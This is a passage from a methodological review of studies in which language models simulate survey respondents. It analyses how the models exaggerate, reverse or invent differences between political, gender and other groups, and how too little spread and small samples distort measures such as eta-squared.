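The largest ratio in the table, 4.8 for the relevance of loyalty, is also the least reliable. The real gap was 0.12 points with a standard error of 0.07, so its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.26. Dividing by a gap that could be zero gives a ratio that could be almost anything. Fieller's method, a standard method for calculating an interval for a ratio, gives 1.8 to 3.0 for the relevance of harm. For loyalty, the interval includes every value above 2.2 as well as large negative values. Among the extreme partisans, the real gap was 0.06 with a standard error of 0.21, so the ratio of 9.7 is meaningless.

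Subtracting the real gap from the stated gap avoids this problem. Participants overstated the loyalty gap by 0.46 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.30 to 0.62. This is clear exaggeration, but it is smaller than the 0.74 points for harm, even though the ratio for harm is less than half as large. These intervals treat the stated and real gaps as independent, although some people contributed to both. Researchers should report the difference for every attribute and the ratio only for attributes whose real gap is far from zero.

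### Models answering as liberals and conservatives

*Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) gave the questionnaire's moral statements to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek chat model and the open model Wizard-Vicuna-30B, and pooled the results. One prompt told the model to answer as a liberal or a conservative. Another gave it a biography typical of one side, such as that of a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa. The human answers came from the same participants as in Graham and colleagues' study, though the gaps between real liberals and conservatives differ somewhat from those above.

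The study reports how far the models' averages were from the human averages, and subtracting these figures gives the gaps between conservatives and liberals. A few of the published signs are inconsistent with the study's other comparisons, so the table uses the signs that fit. For example, the simulated conservatives' error on purity is published as −0.490, but only +0.490 fits the other comparisons.

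| Concern | Real gap | Gap with ideology only | Ratio | Gap with biography | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | −0.55 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.28 | 0.5 |
| Fairness | −0.67 | −0.14 | 0.2 | −0.32 | 0.5 |
| Loyalty | 0.29 | 0.89 | 3.1 | 1.58 | 5.5 |
| Authority | 0.82 | 1.55 | 1.9 | 2.74 | 3.4 |
| Purity | 1.04 | 1.50 | 1.4 | 2.57 | 2.5 |

When the prompt gave only an ideology, the models exaggerated three gaps and nearly erased the other two. The ratio of the average gaps is 1.2, which hides both errors.

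The models may agree more with any moral statement when they play a conservative, and this alone could explain all five results. On every concern, the models' conservative-minus-liberal gap was 0.46 to 0.73 points higher than in the human data. Such a shift would widen the gaps where real conservatives score higher and shrink the gaps where real liberals do. Adding statements that express the opposite view would help to test this explanation, because models with this tendency would also agree more with those statements when playing a conservative.

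These models also erred differently from people. They overstated conservatives' concern for harm and fairness, whereas Graham and colleagues' participants thought conservatives cared much less about both than they do. GPT-3 was closer to the human pattern. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), it gave fairness less weight than real conservatives do when prompted to answer as a conservative, and its answers were less like those of real conservatives than when the prompt mentioned no politics.

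The biographies widened all five gaps, but the criterion doesn't suit biographies well, because the researchers built them from traits that are especially common on one side. A person with most of those traits is probably further from the centre than the average conservative or liberal, so a fairer comparison would use real people with similar traits. The ideology prompt, in contrast, may have narrowed the gaps, because it included an instruction not to emphasise the ideology.

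Models exaggerated differences more consistently when researchers asked them what Democrats and Republicans think. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* found that every model generally predicted larger gaps between the parties than really existed, both on the moral questionnaire and on items from the American National Election Studies, a long-running election survey. On the election survey, the models also exaggerated more than people did. This evidence is relatively strong because the study compares group averages directly.

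A model that exaggerates a group's views can still be more accurate than people's own estimates of that group. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) asked 500 partisans about their attitudes to environmentally friendly products and about those of a typical member of the other party. Democrats' estimates of Republicans' attitudes were about one and a half standard deviations too low. The study's Republican chatbot was also more extreme than real Republicans, but much closer to them than Democrats' estimates were.

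Outside politics, models can make the opposite error. In Li and colleagues' study, the age gap in loneliness among GPT-5.6 Terra's simulated respondents had a ratio of 0.23 in France and 0.36 in Sweden. In Poland and Italy, the gap was in the wrong direction.

### How much a person's group explains

*When Synthetic Users Fail*, by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng, measures how strongly a person's group predicts their answer. The researchers used 10 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS) and 16 from the World Values Survey. For each question, they took the demographic profiles of about 100 real respondents and asked a model to predict each person's answer. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used one prompt to request a single answer and another to request a probability for each option.

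Their main measure is *eta-squared* (η²), the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups:

η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups).

The measure is 0 if every group has the same average answer, and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within a group gives the same answer. The researchers calculated this for the model and for real people, then subtracted the human figure from the model's.

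Eta-squared needs answers with a numerical order, and only three of the ten GSS questions had them. For the others, such as whether people favour the death penalty, the researchers used *Cramér's V*, which is √(χ²/(*nm*)). Here χ² measures how far the table of groups and answers departs from what it would show if group and answer were unrelated, *n* is the number of people, and *m* is one less than the number of groups or of answer options, whichever is smaller. Like eta-squared, V runs from 0 to 1.

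On some questions, political views explained far more of the variation in the models' answers than in real Americans' answers. They explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent in a model's answers. For attitudes to men's and women's roles, they explained about 10 percent of the variation among real Americans and 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers. Cramér's V, a measure of association, was also typically higher for the models, by a median of about 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the GSS.

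The researchers also compared gaps in percentage points. For each question, they calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale and subtracted the lowest share from the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers gave a median gap 2.3 times the real one on the GSS and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. The researchers call the inflation two- to fourfold, although the medians for individual models ranged from 1.3 to 4.7. Sonnet also picked the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the GSS comparisons and 72 percent of the World Values Survey comparisons.

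More capable models were no better. When the prompt asked for probabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.6's median excess in eta-squared was about 0.10 on both surveys, compared with 0.06 for the smaller Haiku.

The models also didn't predict individuals' answers better than a simple lookup table. For an American, the table gives the most common answer among real people with the same education, race, sex and political views, and uses broader groups when there are too few such people. It was right 59 percent of the time on the GSS. Sonnet's best result matched this, while Llama 3.1 8B was about nine points lower. On the World Values Survey, the table was right about 39 percent of the time and the models 17 to 28 percent. The table has a big advantage because it uses real people's answers to the same question the model is given, but this also means it can't predict answers to a question nobody has been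 asked.

### Why too little spread can look like exaggeration

Suppose two equally large groups average 4 and 6 on a scale, with a variance of 9 within each group. The variance between the groups is 1, because each average is one point from the overall average of 5. Eta-squared is therefore 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If a model gets both averages right but its simulated people have a variance of only 1 within each group, eta-squared rises to 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50, even though the model has not exaggerated the 2-point gap between the averages.

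A gap in shares has the same weakness. If each group's answers are normally distributed with a variance of 9, 37 percent of the lower group and 63 percent of the higher group are above 5, a gap of 26 points. With a variance of 1, the shares are 16 and 84 percent, a gap of 68 points.

Cramér's V doesn't solve this problem either. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another favour a policy, V is 0.2. A model that gives its best guess for each person will put everyone in the first group in favour and everyone in the second against, which raises V to 1. Best guesses can also erase a difference. If the real shares are 90 and 60 percent, the model will put both groups at 100 percent. The single-answer prompt in *When Synthetic Users Fail* encourages such guesses because it asks how "this specific person" would respond.

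The paper reports eta-squared, V and gaps in shares, but not the gaps between group averages or the variances within groups, so readers can't calculate the exaggeration ratio for average answers, which is an important check.

Low spread is common enough to make this a serious problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which simulated samples varied too little. In Niszczota and colleagues' figures, the standard deviations of GPT-4's simulated Americans were roughly a third of the real ones. Cutting the standard deviation to a third cuts the variance to a ninth, as in the example above, enough to raise eta-squared from 10 to 50 percent. Most of the result for men's and women's roles could therefore come from low spread.

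Reduced spread within groups cannot by itself explain the result for banks. The same reduction would raise eta-squared from 1.5 percent to about 12 percent, far short of 67 percent. To reach 67 percent with accurate group averages, the variance within groups would have to be less than a hundredth of the real variance. That is practically impossible on a three-point answer scale unless every group's average is almost exactly a whole number. The model must also have widened the gaps between the group averages.

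The overall distributions offer another clue. For two groups of fixed size,

ratio of the gaps = √((η² in the model / η² in people) × (total variance in the model / total variance in people)).

If a model's answers have the right total variance, an eta-squared that is too high means the gap between groups is too wide. When the prompt asked for probabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall distributions on the GSS were close to the real ones, but its median eta-squared was too high by 0.10. This suggests that the model did exaggerate differences between groups, though the match in distributions is an average over all ten questions and eta-squared covers only three.

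The formula also shows why ratios of eta-squared look so large. The researchers call the result for banks a roughly forty-fold exaggeration, but if the total variance were right and there were only two groups, the gap between them would be 6.7 times too large (√(67/1.5)).

People's answers also contain noise that a model's may lack. Someone who says they have "only some" confidence in banks today might say "hardly any" next week. If 40 percent of the variance in real answers is random fluctuation, a trait that explains 10 percent of the variance in answers explains about 17 percent of the variance in stable opinions. A model that represented those opinions perfectly, without the noise, would appear to exaggerate the differences between groups. Group averages don't have this problem, because random fluctuations largely cancel out.

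The same ambiguity affects studies of other traits. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) simulated respondents to three surveys about misinformation. Statistical models explained much more of the variation in the simulated answers than in the real ones. This could mean that the simulated answers had too little random variation. But they also depended too strongly on people's attitudes and behaviour and very little on their social networks, and a lack of random variation alone would not explain that imbalance.

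### How small samples inflate the index

Eta-squared is rarely zero in a small sample, even when the groups do not differ. If *N* people fall into *k* groups that have nothing to do with their answers, the expected eta-squared is about (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1). With 100 people in seven political categories, that is 6/99, or about 0.06. In a survey of thousands, it is almost zero.

This matters because Chen and colleagues calculated the models' figures from about 100 people per question and the human figures from the full surveys, and they mention no correction for the difference in sample size. The median excess on the GSS ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 depending on the model and prompt, so sampling could account for much of it. Running every prompt twice added little information because only 1 to 3 percent of the Claude models' single answers on the GSS changed between runs. The confidence intervals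 come from resampling the same small samples, so they do not remove the bias.

Subtracting the lowest group share from the highest also biases the test towards finding exaggeration. In the GSS, the share of people with a great deal of confidence in banks ranged from 13 to 24 percent across seven political categories, a gap of 11 points. Suppose a perfect simulator drew answers for 14 people in each category. Chance would push some shares up and others down, so the gap would typically be close to 30 points. The perfect simulator would seem to inflate the gap more than twofold, about as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the median comparison.

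A simple correction for eta-squared, 1 − (1 − η²)(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *k*), lowers the model's 0.67 on the bank question only to about 0.65, so the most striking result holds. For the smaller effects, a useful check would be to run the same calculations on the same 100 people's real answers, because any apparent exaggeration there must come from the method.

### A model whose answers hardly changed

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Fathin Difa Robbani reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Changing the identity in the prompt barely changed the model's answers. In one example, Americans aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, but the model's answers differed by only 1.7, a ratio of about 0.15. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

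| | *When Synthetic Users Fail* | *Readable, Faithful, Used* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two Claude and two Llama models | Mistral 7B, mainly its base version |
| Traits in the prompt | Five or seven | Two |
| Model's answer | Written answer or stated probabilities | Next-word probabilities of the option letters |
| Score | Variation explained by one trait | Movement towards the other group's real answers, as a share of total error |

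The scores contradict each other less than they seem to, because one measures movement as a share of total error rather than relative to the real gap between groups. Suppose 50 percent of one group and 54 percent of another support a policy, and a model's figures are 20 and 24 percent. The model gets the 4-point gap exactly right, but changing the identity moves its answer by only 13 percent of its 30-point error. A large movement in the wrong direction would also lower the average, so a model with large but misdirected differences could score near zero. Its eta-squared could still be high, because eta-squared doesn't depend on which group is ahead.

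Still, Mistral's answers carried very little information about groups. When Robbani ranked the groups on each question, the model's ranking correlated with the real one at about .06 to .11 on average, depending on the traits. Rankings from two samples of real people would have correlated above .80.

The choice of model probably explains part of the conflict. Mistral 7B dates from 2023 and is much smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the models Chen and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B is the closest to Mistral 7B in size. It had the smallest median excess in eta-squared with single answers, about 0.03 on each survey, which sampling could explain. Training as an assistant may also matter, because the finished models in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study exaggerated group differences and the base versions did not. But when Robbani tested a finished version of Mistral, changing the identity moved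 its answers by only 3.9 percent of their error, compared with 3.2 percent for the base version on the same questions.

Robbani's results also apply only to option probabilities, which often disagree with what the same model states, as Liu and colleagues found.

The choice of traits also matters, and the studies partly agree about its effect. In Chen and colleagues' study, political views produced the most extreme GSS results. In Robbani's, changing a person's race and political ideology together moved the answers by 9 to 10 percent of their error, while no other pair of traits moved them by more than 4 percent. A model would therefore appear to hardly distinguish between groups if tested only on education and income, but could appear to exaggerate their differences if tested only on ideology.

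Researchers could test this directly with an open model such as Llama 3.3 70B, because they can read its option probabilities as well as its written answers. They could give it the same profiles and Pew questions, and collect option probabilities, written answers and stated distributions. For each method, they would need to publish every group's average and standard deviation next to the survey's, and simulate enough people in each group to keep chance differences small.

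## Detecting differences that the model invents or builds from a group's most distinctive traits

A model can misstate a difference between two groups by exaggerating it, reversing it, or inventing one where the criterion shows none. *Gender bias in machine learning*, which compares labour statistics with mentions of men and women in 43,368 texts, found all three errors in the texts. Men outnumber women by about 3.5 to 1 in skilled farming, forestry and fishing, but by 13.8 to 1 in the texts. Women slightly outnumber men among technicians, but the texts mention 1.4 men for every woman. Professionals are split almost evenly, but the texts mention more men. Models learn from text, so their answers may contain the same errors.

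### Testing a gap that is close to zero

Because the exaggeration ratio breaks down when the real gap is close to zero, each of the three errors needs its own evidence.

| Error | Evidence about the real gap | Evidence about the model's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged | Clearly different from zero | Same direction and clearly larger |
| Reversed | Clearly on one side of zero | Clearly on the other side |
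| Invented | Clearly smaller than any gap that matters | Clearly larger than that |

A survey gap that is not statistically significant does not show that two groups are alike, since a small survey often misses real differences. A better method is an *equivalence test*, in which the researcher chooses the smallest gap that would matter, say 5 percentage points, then checks whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the real gap lies between −5 and +5. With 1,000 people in each group and shares near 50 percent, an observed gap of 1 point has an interval of about −2.7 to 4.7, which is within those limits. With 100 people in each group, the interval extends almost 12 points either way, so the test cannot establish equivalence even if the observed gap is zero, and the researcher should call the result undecided.

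The interval for the model's gap should include variation across wordings as well as across repeated runs, because changing only the wording reversed GPT-5.6 Terra's simulated age gap in Sweden.

The choice of margin, the smallest gap that matters, can determine whether a model is judged to have invented a difference or exaggerated a real one. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) used a survey question about whether women should have an equal role in business and government. On its seven-point scale, Republicans averaged 2.83 and Democrats 2.56. With over 22,000 respondents, that gap of 0.27 is clearly real, but it is only 0.14 standard deviations. Llama 2 70B put the parties 3 points apart. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, the model invented a difference, but with no margin, it enlarged an existing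 one elevenfold.

When attributes are picked because their survey gaps look small, some of those gaps will look small only by chance. Using one half of the survey to select the attributes and the other half to measure the gaps solves this problem.

Researchers studying open-ended text may not have a list of attributes to look for. *StereoTales* (2026) searches models' stories for links between groups and traits, using a significance test and a *lift ratio*, usually a trait's share within a group divided by its share among all characters. It warns that lift depends on how often each group appears. For example, if 10 percent of one group's characters and 2 percent of everyone else's are criminals, lift is 3.6 when the group supplies a tenth of the characters but only 1.7 when it supplies half. A high lift also doesn't show that the link is false. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in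 Large Language Models* therefore treats a consistent link between a group and a trait as one kind of bias and a departure from real-world distributions as another, with only the second measured against an outside standard.

### Why distinctive traits come to mind

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, offer an explanation of how people turn small differences into large ones. They build on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's idea of *representativeness*. A trait is representative of a group if it is relatively more common there than in a comparison group, even if it is rare in both. The measure is a likelihood ratio:

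*R* = share of the group with the trait / share of the comparison group with the trait.

Suppose 10 percent of one group and 2 percent of another have red hair. *R* is 5 for red hair and 90/98, or 0.92, for all other colours. Red hair comes to mind first, so people give it too much weight. In one version of the theory, they multiply each true share by *R* and rescale the results to add up to 100 percent. Red hair gets 10 × 5 = 50 and the other colours get 90 × 0.92 = 83, so the estimate for red hair is 50/133, or 38 percent. Multiplying by the square root of *R* instead gives an estimate of 21 percent, which is closer to the true 10 percent.

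The theory predicts the worst errors when groups are similar. In 2010, about 17 percent of Floridians were 65 or over, compared with 13 percent of all Americans. The most common age bracket was 19 to 44 in both populations. People picture Floridians as old because old age distinguishes Florida. When groups differ greatly, the distinctive trait is often also the common one, as with blond hair among Swedes.

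A stereotype should also change with the comparison group. Bordalo and colleagues tested this by briefly showing 301 people 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 cartoon boys. Some participants saw boys in the same mix of colours, while others saw boys in purple and blue, which made green distinctive of the girls. The share who wrongly named the less common colour as the most common was 35 percent in the first group and 46 percent in the second. The effect was in the same direction in five of six samples from similar experiments, but in only three of five from experiments with ordered categories.

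The same test would work for a language model. A researcher could ask a model what share of Irish people have red hair in two separate conversations, one that also includes a question about Scots and one that also includes a question about Italians. The true share is the same both times, so a consistent change in the estimate would be good evidence of representativeness. The model studies below keep the comparison group fixed, so their evidence is less direct.

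Bordalo and colleagues also analysed political beliefs, using Graham, Nosek and Haidt's data and the American National Election Studies. People overstated the gap between the two sides in 109 of 111 comparisons, by 0.62 scale points on average. Errors tended to be larger on questions where a group's most distinctive answers set it further apart from the other side. Conservatives' most common answer to "It can never be right to kill a human being" was also their most distinctive, and people misjudged conservatives' average by only 0.09 points. On the moral relevance of caring for someone weak, conservatives' most distinctive answers were not their most common, and people misjudged the average by 1.06 points.

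For averages, a simplified version of the theory gives

stated average = real average + γ × (real average − comparison group's real average),

where γ is the strength of the distortion. If two groups really average 5 and 4 and γ is 0.5, people will say 5.5 and 3.5. The stated gap is always 1 + 2γ times the real one. With a positive γ, this formula can produce an enlarged difference but never a reversed one, and a real gap of zero stays at zero.

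The full theory allows a gap in stated averages even when the real averages are equal, because the distributions can still differ in shape. Suppose the shares of group A scoring 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 30, 50, 10 and 10 percent, and those of group B are 25, 52, 21 and 2 percent. Both groups average 2, but a score of 4 is five times as common in A. Multiplying each share by *R* and rescaling gives stated averages of 2.5 for A and 2.2 for B. Researchers should therefore check whether the real distributions differ in shape before concluding that the model invented a gap in averages.

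There is some evidence that models distinguish between how characteristic a trait is and how common it is. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) had twelve models rate various traits on both. Seven rated certain traits that only a minority of a category has as more characteristic, apparently even after accounting for how common the model thought they were. This is relevant to Bian and Cimpian's point about generic beliefs, but it doesn't show that the models overestimate how common such traits are.

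### Six models on Democrats and Republicans

Jeoung and colleagues applied the theory to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B, all since superseded. They used ten questions from the American National Election Studies and a moral questionnaire that 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats had answered. For the election questions, the models placed each party on the scale, and the researchers compared those placements with where the party's supporters placed themselves. Survey respondents had also placed the parties, so the models' accuracy can be compared with that of people.

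On the nine questions with seven-point scales, the two parties' supporters differed by 1.13 points on average. People estimated the gap between the parties at 1.52 points, Llama 2 at 2.15 and GPT-3.5 at 3.70. But on the rights of people accused of crimes, Llama 2 gave both parties a 4, although their supporters differed by 0.49 points.

The criterion probably makes the models look worse than they are. A party's official position may be more extreme than its supporters' views, though this affects the human benchmark too. The dates are a bigger problem for the comparison with people. The survey answers come from many elections, with the women's role question asked from 1972 to 1998, and people placed the parties as they stood at the time. The prompts for the models gave no year, so a model that answered about recent, more polarized parties would seem to exaggerate more than people did.

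On the election questions, the study's γ averages 0.44 for people and 0.59 to 1.66 for the models. These averages depend heavily on the question about women, where dividing by the tiny real gap gives people a γ of 3.26. Without that question, the human average falls from 0.44 to 0.13 and Llama 2's falls from 0.86 to 0.49.

To measure how heavily models weight representative answers, the researchers used

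ε = (stated average − real average) / (*P* − 1),

where *P* is the share of Republicans who chose the two most distinctively Republican answers, divided by the share of Democrats who chose them. If those shares are 40 and 20 percent, *P* is 2. A model that puts the Republican average at 5.6 when it is 5.0 then has an ε of 0.6. For Democrats the sign is reversed, so a positive ε means that the model placed them too far to the left. On the election questions, ε was positive for Democrats in all six models and for Republicans in four.

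A positive ε is weak evidence of representativeness, because it appears whenever a model places a party too far towards its own side, whatever the cause. The evidence is stronger if the errors grow with the distinctiveness of the answers. Jeoung and colleagues illustrate this with two questions. On defence spending, the most common Republican answer was 4 but the most distinctive was 6, and GPT-3.5 placed Republicans 2.01 points too high. On the liberal–conservative scale, the most common answer was also the most distinctive, and the error was only 0.89 points. The other three models show the same pattern, but two questions are too few to establish it.

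### Whether prompts reduced the effect

Jeoung and colleagues tried three prompts to reduce the distortion. The first explained the representativeness heuristic, the second asked the model for reasons, and the third showed the model its first answer and asked it to revise that answer in light of the heuristic. They scored the results with κ, which is based on the answer most distinctive of Republicans in the model's output. To calculate κ, they divided the model's estimate of that answer's share among Republicans by its estimate for Democrats, then divided the result by the answer's real share among Republicans. The table shows average κ on the election questions. The survey data have a κ of 18.

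| Model | Original prompt | Explanation | Reasons | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 115 | 27 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83 | 22 | 22 | 43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69 | 22 | 19 | 41 |
| Gemini Pro | 45 | 27 | 23 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 17 | 9 | 12 |

κ depends on how many times the model runs, so the drops in the first four rows may be less impressive than they look. This is because the researchers added one to every count to avoid dividing by zero. If a model places Republicans at 6 in all 20 runs and never places Democrats there, the resulting ratio is 21 to 1. With five equally consistent runs, it would be 6 to 1.

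The published figures fit this explanation closely. On the liberal–conservative scale, 37 percent of Republicans placed themselves at 6. GPT-4's κ was 56.7 (about 21/0.37) with the original prompt and 16.2 (6/0.37) with both the explanation and the request for reasons. With both, its κ also fell by a factor of 3.5 (21/6) on legal rights, health insurance and government services. This is what would happen if the original prompt ran 20 times, the new prompts ran five times, and GPT-4's placements never changed. The study therefore provides little evidence that the prompts work. Running every prompt equally often and comparing the stated averages would be a better test.

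### Predicting what groups see in inkblots

Political questions have well-known answers, so a model may repeat what it has read. To avoid this, Xinrui Chloe Zhao, Douglas Guilbeault and Amir Goldberg used four Rorschach inkblots and eight abstract artworks in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They asked 300 people to name three objects, three concepts and a feeling that an image brought to mind. For each of five pairs of groups, another 300 people predicted what members of both groups would say. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B did both tasks, answering the first as a member of a group.

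The same two models then predicted the group from the words alone. Each cell gives GPT-4o mini's accuracy, then Llama's, as percentages, with chance at 50 percent.

| Groups | People's own answers | People's predictions | GPT-4o mini's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 49 / 46 | 65 / 57 | 90 / 84 |
| Men and women | 54 / 49 | 75 / 64 | 85 / 71 |
| Introverts and extroverts | 60 / 55 | 77 / 79 | 100 / 100 |
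| City and country people | 51 / 49 | 75 / 67 | 95 / 94 |
| Morning and night people | 52 / 51 | 78 / 72 | 97 / 80 |

People also predicted differences that hardly showed in anyone's own answers, but GPT-4o mini's predictions were easier to tell apart than people's in every row. Llama's predictions could be told apart with similar accuracy, from 72 to 97 percent.

Zhao and colleagues call the models' error *hallucination* because they think the models had nothing to exaggerate. They converted the answers into numbers that represent meaning and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. People's predictions fell fairly close to people's own answers. GPT-4o mini's predictions fell in other parts of the map and split into tight clusters, with no consistent relation to its answers in the first task.

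A two-dimensional map leaves out most of the information, so a direct comparison would be more convincing. A researcher could calculate the average difference in meaning between Republicans' and Democrats' own answers, then correlate it with the difference the model predicts. A correlation near 1 would indicate that the model predicts the right difference, though it may exaggerate its size. A correlation near −1 would indicate that the model reverses the difference. A correlation near 0 would indicate that the model invents one, provided that two halves of the human sample show similar differences.

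The classifiers are a serious weakness because they had no examples of real answers and could use only the associations they already had with each group. Accuracy near chance shows that people's answers did not fit those associations, but Republicans and Democrats might still differ in other ways. A classifier trained on some of the human answers and tested on the rest could find such differences. GPT-4o mini may also be better at classifying answers that contain its own stereotypes. When it was the classifier, accuracy on morning and night people was 19 points higher for its own answers than for human ones, compared with 8 points higher when Llama was the classifier. Changing the classifier made less difference for the other pairs.

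The instructions also encouraged people to find differences by falsely stating that research had found significant ones between the two groups. The models apparently received the same prompt, so this doesn't explain why they went further than people, but a neutral prompt might have led both to invent fewer differences.

According to the abstract, the models continued to hallucinate stereotypes "even when fine-tuned" on participants' data. Fine-tuning normally means further training, but the methods section describes a prompt that gave GPT-4o mini a person's answers to three images and asked for that person's answers to a fourth. The researchers used this method only for people's own interpretations, not for predictions about groups. The simulated answers were too alike, but they were almost as similar between groups as within them, which matches the human pattern. The result therefore shows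 a lack of variety. The experiment did not test whether such data would stop the model from inventing group differences.

Both models were small and old. The 80 repetitions of each prompt add little evidence because there were only 12 images and GPT-4o mini's answers varied little.

### Women's and men's ages at work

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines age, which can be checked against objective data. US census data show no clear difference in age between working women and men, but in more than 1.3 million online images, women looked or were younger. The researchers matched Google images of 867 occupations to the five broad industries for which the census reports age by gender. In sales, women were older than men in every census year, but men were older in the images. In management, the images showed a larger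 age gap than any census year did.

One study scored 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", by how old and how male they are in the internal word representations of GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019. Categories that scored as more male also tended to score as older, with a correlation of .87. Eight other language models showed the same pattern. The scores have no unit, so they cannot show by how many years a model represents women as too young.

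In a second test, in June 2024, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for perceived age, ethnicity and popularity. The women were 1.6 years younger than the men in the same occupation and had 0.9 years less experience. When the model chose the names and genders itself, the age gap was 1.3 years.

People made a similar mistake in a separate experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues. Participants who thought an occupation was mostly female estimated the average age of its workers as 2.15 years lower than did participants who thought it was mostly male. In the census, an occupation's share of women is not correlated with the median age of its workers.

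The criterion does not quite fit the résumés, because the census data do not give ages by gender within each occupation. Women could be two years younger than men in every occupation and still be the same age overall, if more of them worked in occupations with older staff. Job applicants may also differ in age from people already in work. Even if the true gap is zero, GPT-4o mini's gap of 1.6 years is an error of about 0.11 standard deviations, since American workers' ages have a standard deviation of roughly 14 years. That counts as an invented difference if the smallest gap that matters is one year, but as accurate under Jussim's cut-off of 0.25 standard deviations.

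## Measuring whether a group is described as too uniform

A model can get a group's average right and still misjudge how much its members differ, an error Judd and Park call dispersion inaccuracy. Suppose a group rates a policy from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), and 20 percent choose each number. A model simulates 100 members, of whom 80 answer 3, 10 answer 2 and 10 answer 4. Both averages are 3, but anyone relying on the simulation would conclude that nobody strongly opposes the policy, when a fifth of the group does.

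People may make a similar mistake about groups they don't belong to. The *out-group homogeneity effect* is the tendency to see members of another group as less diverse and more stereotypical than those members see themselves.

### How psychologists measure perceived spread

In the *range task*, participants mark where a group's average member falls on an attribute, then where its highest and lowest members fall. The distance between the highest and the lowest is the perceived spread. Alternatively, participants estimate how many members fall at each point of the attribute's scale, and the researcher calculates the standard deviation. A *percentage task* measures how stereotypical the group seems. Participants estimate what share of the group has each attribute, and the score is the average for stereotypic attributes minus the average for counterstereotypic ones.

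Judd and colleagues gave Black and white first-year students the range and percentage tasks. The ranges below are averages of the published figures for stereotypic and counterstereotypic attributes.

| Measure and perceivers | Judging Black students | Judging white students |
|---|---|---|
| Range, Black students | 12.7 | 12.9 |
| Range, white students | 15.3 | 16.1 |
| Stereotypicality, Black students | 26.1 points | 31.5 points |
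| Stereotypicality, white students | 15.2 points | 19.4 points |

The range task showed no out-group homogeneity in either group. On the percentage task, only the Black students showed the expected pattern, judging white students more stereotypically than their own group. But the white students also judged white students more stereotypically, by a similar amount, so perhaps both groups had a stronger stereotype of white students than of Black students.

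The effect did appear among both Black and white respondents in a survey of 354 adults in Cincinnati. Black adults' stereotypicality scores were 26.1 for white people and 22.2 for Black people, while white adults' scores were 18.6 for Black people and 12.8 for white people. The survey used only the percentage task, so it did not measure perceived spread.

Showing that anyone was wrong would require comparing these figures with a criterion, such as the standard deviation of the group members' own ratings. The range is also a poor measure of accuracy because it grows with the size of the group. If an attribute follows a normal distribution, the highest and lowest of 50 people are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, and those of 1,000 people about 6.5. Both sets of students gave white students a wider range, which may be partly because there were more white students on campus.

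### Measuring the spread of a model's answers

The right measure depends on the kind of answer the model gives. In the table, *p* is the share of answers in each category.

| Measure | Formula | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of standard deviations | Model's standard deviation / people's | Ordered scales |
| Entropy, in bits | −Σ*p* log₂ *p* | Unordered options |
| Probability of differentiation | 1 − Σ*p*² | Unordered options and single words |
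| Cosine similarity | (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*), averaged over pairs of texts | Stories and other free text |

In the policy example, the standard deviation is 0.45 for the model's answers and 1.41 for the group's, a ratio of 0.32. Entropy is highest when every option is equally common. With four options, that maximum is 2 bits, and entropy falls to 1.36 bits when the shares are 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent. The probability of differentiation, the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ, falls from 0.75 to 0.48 for the same change in shares. Neither entropy nor the probability of differentiation takes account of the order of the options. A group split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same entropy as one split evenly between 3 and 4, although its standard deviation is four times as large.

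For a yes-or-no question, the spread gives no information beyond the average. If 60 percent of a group say yes and a model's figure is 90 percent, the model's standard deviation is 0.61 times the group's, but the error in the percentage fully explains that difference. The problem is milder on longer scales, where answers near one end still have little room to vary.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared models' predictions for individual people with those people's answers in four public datasets. The median ratio of the predictions' standard deviation to that of the human answers was 0.63 across a collection of 18 studies, 0.58 in a long survey of about 2,000 people, 0.49 in a set of social science experiments and 0.99 on questions from a 2016 election survey. In the 18 studies, where the model was GPT-4.1, the shape of the distributions was also wrong. The skewness (lopsidedness)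 of GPT-4.1's predictions had a correlation of only .40 with that of the human answers, compared with .75 for human answers shifted and narrowed to match the model's averages and spread.

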